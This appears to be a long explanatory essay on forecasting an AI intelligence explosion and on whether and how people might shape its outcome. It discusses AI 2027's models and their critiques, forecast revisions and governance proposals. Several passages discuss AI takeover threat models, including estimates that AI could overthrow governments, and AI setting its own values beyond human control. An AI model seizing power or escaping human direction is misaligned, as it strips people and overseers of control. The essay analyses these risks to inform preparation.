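2. *Automating research taste.* "Research taste" is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human AI researchers unnecessary.
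3. *The explosion itself.* AI improves AI until it is superintelligent, which here means twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional, at virtually every mental task.

Like Tadepalli, the forecasters run their model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges they chose, a method called *Monte Carlo simulation*. The share of runs that reach superintelligence by a certain year is the model's probability for that year. The method can't improve the assumptions. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of them come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

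The guesses matter most in the third stage. With the median settings, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the runs, the doublings got faster. Some runs went from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the explosion stalled until the company got more computing power.

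The forecasters then used their judgement to adjust the model's results. Eli Lifland, one of the model's main authors, moved his median timeline from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He also raised the chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years, from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's effects on chip-making and the wider economy. Kokotajlo thought the model was the best anyone had built of an intelligence explosion, but he didn't have much trust in its dates and had even less in its estimates of takeoff speed.

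### Two curves through the same points

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which examined how the original forecasters had dated the first milestone, a superhuman coder. The forecasters had given about 40% of their probability to a curve on which the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can handle, first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time. These doubling times add up to 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite, whether it starts at fifteen nanoseconds or fifteen minutes. The forecasters hadn't allowed for any uncertainty in the 10%.

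titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. They matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The critique also compares six possible curves, each with a plausible story behind it. Their dates for superhuman coders range from less than a year away to never.

The forecasters replied in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, agreeing that many curves fit the data and conceding several mistakes. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic found moved one of their median dates from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut their estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. But they defended the accelerating curve because, by their definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every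 length has an infinite time horizon, which a trend that doubles at a steady rate never reaches.

This is a reasonable argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point, if AI ever becomes that capable. But it doesn't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the date depends on both. The curve might start to bend when AI can do an hour's work, or only when it can do ten years' work.

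The group's own improvements to its model changed the forecast even more. With median settings, the December 2025 model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old model did. About three of those years came from modelling research more realistically, for example by including diminishing returns and the computing power that experiments need. The forecasters said that better modelling had changed their views more than new data had. If so, the range of dates from a single model is too narrow, because it leaves out the chance that the model's equations are wrong.

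Later changes also depended partly on judgement. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. There were new test results, but Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to automated coding, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

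### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Scores on a well-known programming test had risen more slowly than predicted, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted. Most of the story's general descriptions, such as impressive but unreliable coding agents, were on schedule.

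Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like test scores and data centre construction. AI's effect on the speed of AI research, which drives everything later in the story, was only 17% of the predicted level. The forecasters answered that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the story's figures. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful, but customers pay for many things that don't speed up research.

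By November the same forecasters had concluded that this effect was about five months ahead of the story, though in February it had been among the worst predictions. A reader who trusted the early grades would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the most important number. The grades also cover only the part of the story in which people did most of the research, so they don't test what *AI 2027* says about superintelligence or life after it.

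### The revisions of November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, led several forecasters to change their dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (If progress without AI would have been 1.2 times its earlier speed, then 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.) Three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Lifland's previous median was around 2030.

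They reached this conclusion in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the growth in staff's self-reported productivity gains from AI gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that matched the 1.7 gave February 2027. These dates are close together, but most of the methods use data from the same short period, much of it from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is wrong, several of the dates are wrong in the same direction. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace corresponds to an AI speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.1.

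The February date is also doubtful because the model gave less than a 4% chance to what actually happened. The model may simply be wrong, and the few runs that matched may be poor guides to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, also gave risk estimates that month, speaking for himself. He sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He also puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if people build AI as fast as they can (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The two figures can't simply be multiplied to get a one in six chance of takeover within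 a year, because the second isn't limited to superintelligence that arrives in the next year, and the two may not rest on the same assumptions.

Others were less sure. thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who fear AI risks think the extreme ones are a few years away, not a few months. It also describes these forecasters as a small community. They read each other's work and were all reacting to the same heavily redacted report, so the fact that several changed their minds in the same week shouldn't be counted as several independent pieces of evidence.

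### How far informed people differ

People who discuss these forecasts often compare numbers that answer different questions:

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI makes human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down | More likely than not |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% |
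| thezvi | AI can take over AI research in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government exists within a year, if nobody slows down | About 33% |
| Christiano | AI takes over, if people build it as fast as they can | About 50% |

Only the last row is about what happens after takeoff. The others give the probability that AI will have certain abilities by a certain date. Two people could agree on all of those probabilities and still disagree about whether AI would obey anyone, or whether most people would be better off.

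Small changes in a question can also change the answer a lot. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap shows that many of the answers weren't carefully worked out.

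People still disagree when they answer the same question. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the world needs a serious plan in either case, since even a one in five chance of something this large is a good reason to prepare.

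Larger groups are also divided. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel to predict how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030. On average, they expected 23% to choose a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer, and 28% to choose a "slow" one. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, treated a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration by 2030 as all plausible.

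*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first gets very good at coding and then gradually takes over research, but their predictions diverged after that point. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though sixteen of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. One researcher at an AI company who expected self-improvement compared it to an event horizon and couldn't picture what lay beyond.

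In a study by Field and colleagues, company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched one supposed limit after another disappear. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI, and sceptics added that companies have to impress investors. Both explanations could be true. Firsthand experience is valuable, but people who expect an explosion are also more likely to take a job at an AI company. The study can't show how common these views are, because most of the 182 people invited didn't take part, and the researchers found some of those who did through recommendations.

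### Why the whole story is less likely than its parts

Suppose someone forecasts the following:

1. AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027.
2. Software improvements then produce superintelligence within a year.
3. One company keeps its lead throughout.
4. That company's owners and the government end up sharing power.

If each of the four steps has a 70% chance and the steps are independent, the whole story has about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so it will probably not come true even though each step is likely. The result is also sensitive to the chance assigned to each step, falling to 13% at 60% and rising to 41% at 80%.

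In reality, the steps aren't independent. For example, a very fast explosion would make it easier for one company to keep its lead, so the third step becomes more likely if the second happens. The right number for each step is therefore its chance given that the earlier steps have happened. If all four always happened together or not at all, the whole story would have a 70% chance.

People tend to find a story more convincing as it gets more detailed, although adding details can't make it more likely. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in the coming year. They asked another group about a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California. The second group gave higher estimates, although any such flood would also be a flood in North America.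 *AI 2027* tells a story with hundreds of details, so its readers are prone to the same mistake.

Multiplying can also mislead in the other direction, because an outcome can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. If software alone doesn't produce superintelligence, better chips might do it a few years later. If the leading company has a setback, another might overtake it. A person could give the four-step story a 24% chance and still give superintelligence by 2035 a much higher one. Someone who splits a forecast into twenty necessary steps can make almost any outcome look impossible, especially if they forget the other ways to reach it.

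### What an unlikely scenario is good for

A school might hold a fire drill that assumes a fire starts in the kitchen at eleven o'clock on a Tuesday. That exact fire is very unlikely, but the drill can still reveal that the back door is locked, which would matter in almost any fire.

The AI Futures Project also compares writing scenarios to running war games about an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody expects a real war to follow the game, but the players may find weaknesses they would have missed in a general discussion. Someone who writes out an intelligence explosion month by month has to decide who knows about the new AI, who can switch it off and how long a decision takes. A plan that fails at one of these points probably needs changing even if the dates in the scenario are wrong.

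Detailed scenarios also contain predictions that people can check, like a particular test score in mid-2025, whereas "AI will transform society" is compatible with almost any news. And they can show people what to watch for, such as a company keeping its best models for its own research.

One scenario isn't enough, because people may prepare for it and neglect the others. The AI Futures Project ran a contest to encourage other scenarios, and titotal wrote one about a very different future but said it wasn't a forecast. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it depends on the crucial events coming in 2027, or on their coming later.

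### Which claims deserve the most confidence?

Forecasts of the period after takeoff combine claims that deserve very different levels of confidence. From most to least secure, they are roughly these:

1. *Physical limits and incentives.* No AI can send a signal faster than light or run a data centre without electricity, however intelligent it is. These limits are almost certain, but they rule out very little. Incentives are somewhat less certain. A company that falls behind will usually want to catch up, and an AI with a large unfinished project will usually have some use for more computing power, but both can have reasons to hold back.
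2. *That AI will speed up AI research.* There is already some direct evidence for this. It also doesn't require a runaway feedback loop, because a large workforce of AI researchers could make progress faster even if the pace then levelled off. The remaining doubt is mainly about how large and lasting the speed-up will be, and whether people will allow it.
3. *How fast progress will be.* This depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much research needs extra computing power. Estimates of both include values that lead to an explosion and values that don't. Small errors also compound. If capability doubles every three months, it grows about a millionfold in five years, but if it doubles every four months, it grows only about 33,000-fold.
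4. *Who leads.* It is fairly easy to list the companies that could lead, because few can afford enough computing power. It is much harder to say which of them will, since this depends on the speed of progress and also on single events, such as a theft, a court ruling or one team's discovery. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both worry that China could steal the leading company's AI or its methods. One successful theft could reverse a forecast that had been right about everything else.
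5. *The political and moral order afterwards.* This depends on everything above, on what the AI systems want and on what billions of people will accept. There are no past cases to learn from. Many of the questions have no agreed test, either. Observers could count how many people control the most powerful AI, but they might never agree on whether the result was just.

The ranking compares claims that are about equally precise. A vague political forecast, such as "governments will argue over who controls superintelligence", is more likely to be true than an exact forecast about speed, such as "progress will be 3.1 times as fast in 2028". Forecasters can become more confident by making vaguer claims, but a claim that no outcome could refute doesn't help anyone plan.

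The order also explains why a good record of forecasting test scores is little evidence that someone can forecast the last two items. A forecaster might predict the speed of progress perfectly and still not know who would be in charge at the end.

### False precision and false calm

The forecast of "February 2027" came from a model that its own developers suspected was wrong, filtered to fit an estimate that could easily be off by half, so it is less certain than such a specific date suggests. Reporting the full range helps, but a range can also be falsely precise because it covers only the uncertainties that somebody put into the model. Forecasters can reduce this problem by using several models with different structures, saying which numbers are guesses, and showing how the forecast changes when a guess does.

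The opposite error is to conclude from uncertainty that things will probably stay much as they are. That forecast needs evidence too. In the growth equation discussed earlier, a returns exponent of 0.9 made growth slower than exponential, yet capability still rose about a thousandfold in ten years. Someone who doesn't know whether the exponent is 0.9 or 1.1 doesn't know whether growth will be very large or far larger, but has no reason in that model to expect almost none. The model could be wrong, but someone who expects little change for that reason should explain what is wrong with it.

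titotal and the forecasters they criticised agree that people should make plans that can survive extreme uncertainty. They disagree about whether that requires numbers. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades. Going because AI is "too speculative" to consider assumes that it will change legal work slowly. Refusing to go because the future is too uncertain assumes that it may change legal work soon. He would rather the student guess a probability, even a rough one, so that the assumption is visible.

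He also points out that "extreme uncertainty" can mean very different things. Spreading the chance of human-level AI evenly over the next thousand years gives it only a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten. Someone who makes this seemingly neutral forecast is nearly certain that the companies now trying to build it will fail for at least a decade.

### Could AI forecasters see further?

AI systems now rival strong human forecasters in some contests. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, ahead of hundreds of people. An AI forecaster can read far more than a person and update its answers every hour. It could also check a complicated model for mistakes, and might have found the bug in the *AI 2027* code before publication.

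Forecasting with AI systems should improve predictions of things like next year's test scores and computing costs. It won't help as much with what follows takeoff. Forecasting contests ask mostly about the next few weeks or months, and an AI system's good record on those questions is no better evidence that it can predict an intelligence explosion than a person's would be. Asking more systems may not help much either, because a thousand copies of one model can all give the same wrong answer, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

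More capable forecasters would still face Vinge's problem, because they would have to predict successors more capable than themselves. They might do better on questions where physical limits or incentives leave few possibilities.

AI could make long-range forecasting easier to study. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1900, ask it to forecast the twentieth century, and score its answers immediately instead of waiting decades. They could repeat this for other dates to learn which kinds of forecasts are accurate fifty years ahead. They would have to make sure that the training texts contained no later knowledge. Every test would also cover a period when people did the inventing, so the results might not apply to a period when AI does.

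## Should people try to choose the shape of an intelligence explosion?

Forecasters know least about the outcomes people would most want to choose, such as who will hold power after an intelligence explosion and how everyone else will live. Some writers conclude that people should settle as much as they can beforehand. Others think people shouldn't try to direct anything when they can foresee so little. "Choosing" can mean anything from agreeing that no country may claim the Moon to writing down the goals of a superintelligence, and a good argument against writing down those goals may be a weak one against the Moon agreement.

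### The case for choosing early

One argument against trying is that superintelligence will make the effort pointless. If AI takes over, agreements between people won't matter, and if it does what people want, they can ask it to solve whatever problems remain. On this view, the only thing worth working on now is making AI do what people want.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. For example, there may be little point in screening drug candidates by hand this year if AI will soon do it far faster. But they argue that other problems can't wait.

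Some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a government. The group would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of AI seizing power by itself, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have some power.

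Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to sign afterward. Suppose the United States and China each fear losing the race to superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, because the first fifth is worth much more to a country than the last. So they could agree in advance that the winner will share.

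The winner also has to keep its promise, and by then nobody may be strong enough to force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help to enforce treaties, for instance if two countries verifiably built their automated armies to obey a treaty. But that technology might not exist yet when the countries need to make the deal.

Preparation can also take longer than the explosion. Countries often need years to negotiate a treaty, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how faster progress would affect decisions by imagining the twentieth century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed a decision within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier. AI advisers might help leaders think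 faster, but only if leaders already trusted them enough to listen.

The final reason is *lock-in*, which happens when a situation becomes very hard to reverse. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might change their minds, whereas an army of robots could keep obeying him for as long as it worked. Scriptures and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy them exactly, and a ruler with advanced AI might be able to copy a whole regime in the same way. No regime has ever had this technology, so nobody knows how well it would work. But an early decision can matter even if it doesn't last forever. The most recent major international agreement on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and countries will probably make important new agreements on space by about 2027.

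If people don't choose the shape of an intelligence explosion, competition will determine it. Suppose ten countries are developing a dangerous technology that makes their economies grow, and one of them skips the safety tests. It pulls ahead, and some of the others drop their own tests to keep up. They end up in a world without safety tests, which none of them wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a slower version, in which people hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better, until they have little influence left.

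They acknowledge that competition has mostly been good for people, for example by making products cheaper. The argument shows that doing nothing has consequences too, but not that a deliberate choice would have better ones.

### What planners don't know

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is spread among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what her customers have stopped buying, and an engineer knows which machine is about to break. Prices let them adjust to each other without anyone collecting all this information.

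Something similar may apply to AI. Nobody knows which uses of it will be valuable, so it may be best to let many people try things and copy what works. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology, argues for "permissionless innovation" in AI. He thinks governments should mostly limit themselves to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards.

Governments have often regulated new technologies badly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Another example is a 2024 California bill that would have covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the world's best models, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

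This objection is strong against detailed plans, such as deciding in 2026 which jobs AI should do in 2036, but weaker against general rules, which Hayek himself supported. For example, lawmakers can forbid companies from using AI to overthrow the government without knowing what AI will be used for in 2036.

Hayek's argument also depends on conditions that an intelligence explosion might remove. Trial and error works when people can recover from their errors, and they may not be able to recover from a war or a coup. It also requires many people to try different things. If one company got far ahead of everyone else, it would become something like the central planner Hayek warned about, so people who agree with him have a reason to want rules that prevent this.

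Winter and Bullock add that people who want no new rules usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and if AI had comparable military uses, few people would want to leave it entirely to the market.

### Who would do the choosing?

Anyone who could choose the shape of an intelligence explosion for the whole world would already have enormous power. To slow down every AI project, for example, an authority would have to know what every large data centre was doing and be able to shut it down. It could then shut down its critics' projects and let its friends continue theirs. AI surveillance that could find people making biological weapons could also find people organising a protest.

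Winter and Bullock take this danger seriously. In *Import AI 456*, Anthropic co-founder Clark reports that they advise against greatly expanding governments' emergency powers and argue that the modest powers they do recommend would be hard to abuse. Clark supports their recommendations but isn't fully reassured. He points out that a determined government can often use a legal power more forcefully than its drafters imagined.

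The usual reply is that somebody will have this power anyway. If no government limits what an AI company can do, its unelected owners may end up making the choice. This is a good reply to people who think that leaving AI alone would keep power dispersed, but it doesn't justify giving all the power to a government instead. It is a reason to prefer limits that apply to everyone, including whoever enforces them. For instance, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip-making across several democracies, so that no single government or company controls them all.

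### Present values may be wrong

Suppose people had been able to fix the world's values permanently in 1800. Slavery was legal in much of the world, and women could vote almost nowhere. Many thoughtful people saw nothing wrong with this, and nobody could have corrected their values later. People today probably have moral blind spots too.

Nobody knows whether future AI systems will have experiences that matter morally. Asking them may not help, because companies will have commercial reasons to make some systems act as if they have feelings and to train others to deny having them. If people wrongly decided that AI systems had no feelings, they might mistreat billions of them. The opposite mistake could also be serious. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if every copy of an AI system had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would have most of the political power.

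This is a strong reason not to lock in today's values, but it doesn't justify leaving the outcome to competition, because the winner of a race in 2028 would also have the values of 2028 and might lock them in. Keeping the future open may require some deliberate early choices, such as limits on how much power anyone can gain. MacAskill has called this the "lock-in paradox", since people might need to lock in a few institutions to avoid locking in everything else.

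### Can anyone know whether a choice will help?

A more general objection is that nobody can know the long-run effects of anything they do. The philosopher Hilary Greaves illustrates this in *Cluelessness* (2016) with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, which slightly delays other people they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds can change which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows partly from helping the old lady.

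The good and bad effects of an act almost certainly won't cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the good and bad totals will typically differ by about 80 times the size of a single effect. So nobody can know whether helping the old lady will make history go better.

Greaves argues that this kind of cluelessness, which she calls "simple", shouldn't affect what people decide. There is no more reason to think that helping the old lady will lead to a future tyrant's birth than to think that *not* helping her will. The two possibilities balance, so the expected value of helping depends only on the effects people can foresee.

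Greaves thinks "complex" cluelessness, which arises when there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to compare them, is a real problem. For example, a law that slows down the leading AI company might give researchers time to make AI safer, but it might also let a more careless rival catch up, or delay an AI system that would have prevented a pandemic. These possibilities don't mirror each other like the two about the tyrant, so people can't assume that they balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes.

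However, leaving AI alone is also a choice with unknowable effects. Someone who can't tell whether the law would help can't tell whether rejecting it would help either, so cluelessness doesn't support doing nothing. People may still have good reasons to act that don't depend on the distant future, such as not wanting to live under a dictatorship themselves.

#### How quickly influence fades

Even a clearly good choice might not make a difference for long. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney built two models to find out how much this matters. *Longtermism* is the view that people should choose what to do mainly by how their actions affect the far future.

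His key parameter, *r*, is the average number of "exogenous nullifying events" per year. A nullifying event makes it no longer matter whether the original effort succeeded. For example, suppose people try to secure a treaty that prevents any country from dominating the world. If they succeed, a coup that ends the treaty would be a nullifying event. If they fail, a later conference that agrees to the same terms would also be one.

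If events that would erase a difference happen on average r times a year, the chance that the difference lasts *t* years is e^(−rt). At one event per century (r = 0.01), it has a 37% chance of lasting a hundred years but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand. At one event every 10,000 years (r = 0.0001), it has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce the risk of human extinction. He makes a deliberately pessimistic estimate that the money would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. In his simpler model, people stay on Earth and the far future contains 6 billion years of healthy life per year, so the benefit is:

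expected benefit ≈ (2 × 10^−14) × (6 × 10^9) / r = 0.00012 / r

To exceed 10,000, r has to be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. In his other model, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The amount at stake then grows with the volume of space they occupy, and r only has to be below 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. The results are very sensitive to r:

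| Average time between nullifying events | Benefit if people stay on Earth | Benefit if people settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

The benefits are multiples of what the public health programmes would achieve.

Nobody knows the value of r, and Tarsney argues that people should average over the possibilities instead of picking one, which favours the far future. Even if there were only a 1% chance that nullifying events come a million years apart, and no benefit otherwise, reducing extinction risk would be about 470,000 times as good as public health under the second model. But the case for reducing extinction risk would then depend entirely on an unlikely scenario with an enormous benefit. Tarsney leaves open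 whether people should let such small probabilities decide what they do.

Lock-in would lower r. If advanced AI makes it possible for a constitution to last a million years, its writers will have far more influence than the writers of any earlier constitution. But a bad constitution would last just as long. Tarsney's model assumes that an effort makes a good outcome more likely, and shows how quickly the benefit fades. It can't be used to determine whether a particular effort will do good or harm, which is Greaves's problem.

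### Choosing a procedure instead of an outcome

If people don't know what the best future would be, they could try to choose a good way of finding out. Some proposals leave most of this work to a superintelligence, while others leave it to people.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed giving a superintelligence the goal of carrying out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so a helpful AI should give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and to act where those wishes agreed.

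This procedure settles whose wishes count and roughly how to improve them, without anyone having to write down the right values. It could also give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI, since any builder who followed it would get the same result. It leaves open whether people's improved wishes would agree about much. A devout monk and a hedonist might each become wiser and still want different worlds. The result might also depend on what people learned first. The builders wouldn't need to predict the future, but they would have to define the procedure precisely and correctly, perhaps with no second chance.

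Bostrom named this general approach *indirect normativity* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The builders specify how to find the right standard, and the superintelligence works out what it is. He also considers telling the superintelligence to do what is morally right, since it would probably be better than people at moral philosophy. This would help if even people's improved wishes turned out to be cruel. But there may be no moral facts for the AI to find, or morality might demand more than people can accept, such as turning all available matter into machines that feel pleasure. Bostrom therefore suggests a compromise in which the AI follows people's improved wishes as long as they are morally permissible.

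Both proposals require very little foresight about politics or technology, but they require a lot of confidence in engineering. AI companies can't yet reliably give a model a simple goal, let alone one like this. If a company claimed to have built such an AI, everyone else would also have to trust that it had used the agreed procedure and not its own preferences.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that humanity first reduce the risk of destroying itself and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, thinking about what to do with its future. MacAskill has also supported this idea, which they call the *long reflection*. People would think before doing anything irreversible, but the proposal leaves open what they would conclude, who would take part and how anyone would know when to stop.

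People would need to foresee which actions are irreversible, and then prevent everyone from taking them. Hanson objects that this would require something like a world government, which might be worse than the mistakes it prevented and might never give up its power. A narrower restriction would avoid some of these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a while. If a company launched a probe at 99% of the speed of light, anyone who waited a year would have almost no chance of catching it. The agreement would restrict only one rare and expensive activity, so most people wouldn't notice it.

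The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) proposed using AI to enforce the delay. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control many robots. It would stop anyone from building dangerous technologies, including a more powerful AI, while helping to end disease and poverty. It could not change its goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

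The AI Nanny would give people time, but it leaves open what its successor should value. It also requires more foresight than the long reflection does. Its builders would have to solve much of the problem of controlling a powerful AI before the delay began, although the delay is meant to give people time to solve it. They would also have to be right that an AI could police the world without becoming a tyrant. If they were wrong, people would have no obvious way to remove it.

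Winter and Bullock's proposal, *radical optionality*, is the least ambitious. Governments would avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on preparing to make good ones later, for example by hiring experts and collecting information from AI companies. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) describes the aim as "preserving democratic governments' ability to make good decisions". Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes justify funding a particular measure even if there is a 95% chance that the money will be wasted.

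This proposal answers the knowledge objection well, because governments wouldn't have to guess in 2026 what AI will be like in 2030. But it leaves open what they should do with their new abilities, and it still depends on forecasts. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that governments will have to oversee it in some way, and that they need years to prepare. Avoiding strict rules in the meantime also relies on nothing irreversible happening before governments are ready. If takeoff lasts three months and a government needs six to agree on a response, it won't be able to use most of its options.

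### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

In November 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that people may be having the wrong debate. He thinks an intelligence explosion would be extremely important if it happened, but doubts that arguing about it is useful.

Smith's first argument is that people can't do much about an intelligence explosion. If AI can start one once it is good enough, it will eventually become good enough. Halving the pace of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing an explosion would require stopping AI progress completely, and Smith agrees with Vinge that competition makes this impossible. He also expects AI safety research to fall behind immediately, so a superintelligent AI would decide its own values.

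Smith's second argument is that AI may become just as powerful without an explosion. In three years it went from struggling with addition to solving problems no mathematician had solved, and nobody counts this as an explosion. Smith expects AI to surpass people at most things fairly soon even at the present rate.

He is most convincing about how high AI capability will go and which kinds of work it will reach. If steady progress leads to AI that is better than people at nearly everything, people will have to live with such AI whether or not there is an explosion, and only capability beyond that level depends on one. He also points out that new technologies often change an industry suddenly. Once electric power became worthwhile for factories, their productivity rose quickly for a while. Steady progress in AI could likewise bring sudden change to one industry after another.

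Smith's argument is weaker about speed. He jokes that people could use a few extra years to visit some new restaurants, but they could also negotiate a treaty or train a government's staff. An explosion would make such work much harder, because AI could change enough to make a law useless before legislators passed it.

An explosion could also affect who has the most powerful AI, because a lead of a few months gives a much larger advantage when capability is rising faster. It might therefore put one company or country far ahead, when steady progress might have left several able to check each other.

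Smith's argument is weakest on the question of whom the explosion would serve. Even if people can't decide whether it happens, they may be able to influence who owns the AI and what its owners promise to share. A superintelligence that chose its own values would choose them using the values it already had, so its training could still matter. Vinge, whom Smith quotes to show that nobody can stop the Singularity, also thought people could set its initial conditions.

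## Who could steer an intelligence explosion, and by what means?

Only a few groups could directly change the course of an intelligence explosion. The companies that build the most capable models decide when to train a new one and whether it may help develop its successor. Governments can require those companies to report on their work, delay it or stop it. Chip makers, and the governments that control chip exports, influence how much computing power everyone else can get. Voters, researchers and smaller countries mostly have to work through one of these groups.

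Each of the main proposals would affect some senses of shape more than others:

| Means | Who could impose it | What it would mainly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on research automation and generation times | Governments | Nothing directly, but other measures depend on them |
| Auditors inside companies | Companies or governments | Whom and what the explosion serves |
| Waiting periods and limits on capability gains | Governments, or companies acting together | Speed |
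| Pauses at set thresholds | Companies or governments | Speed, and height while the pause lasts |
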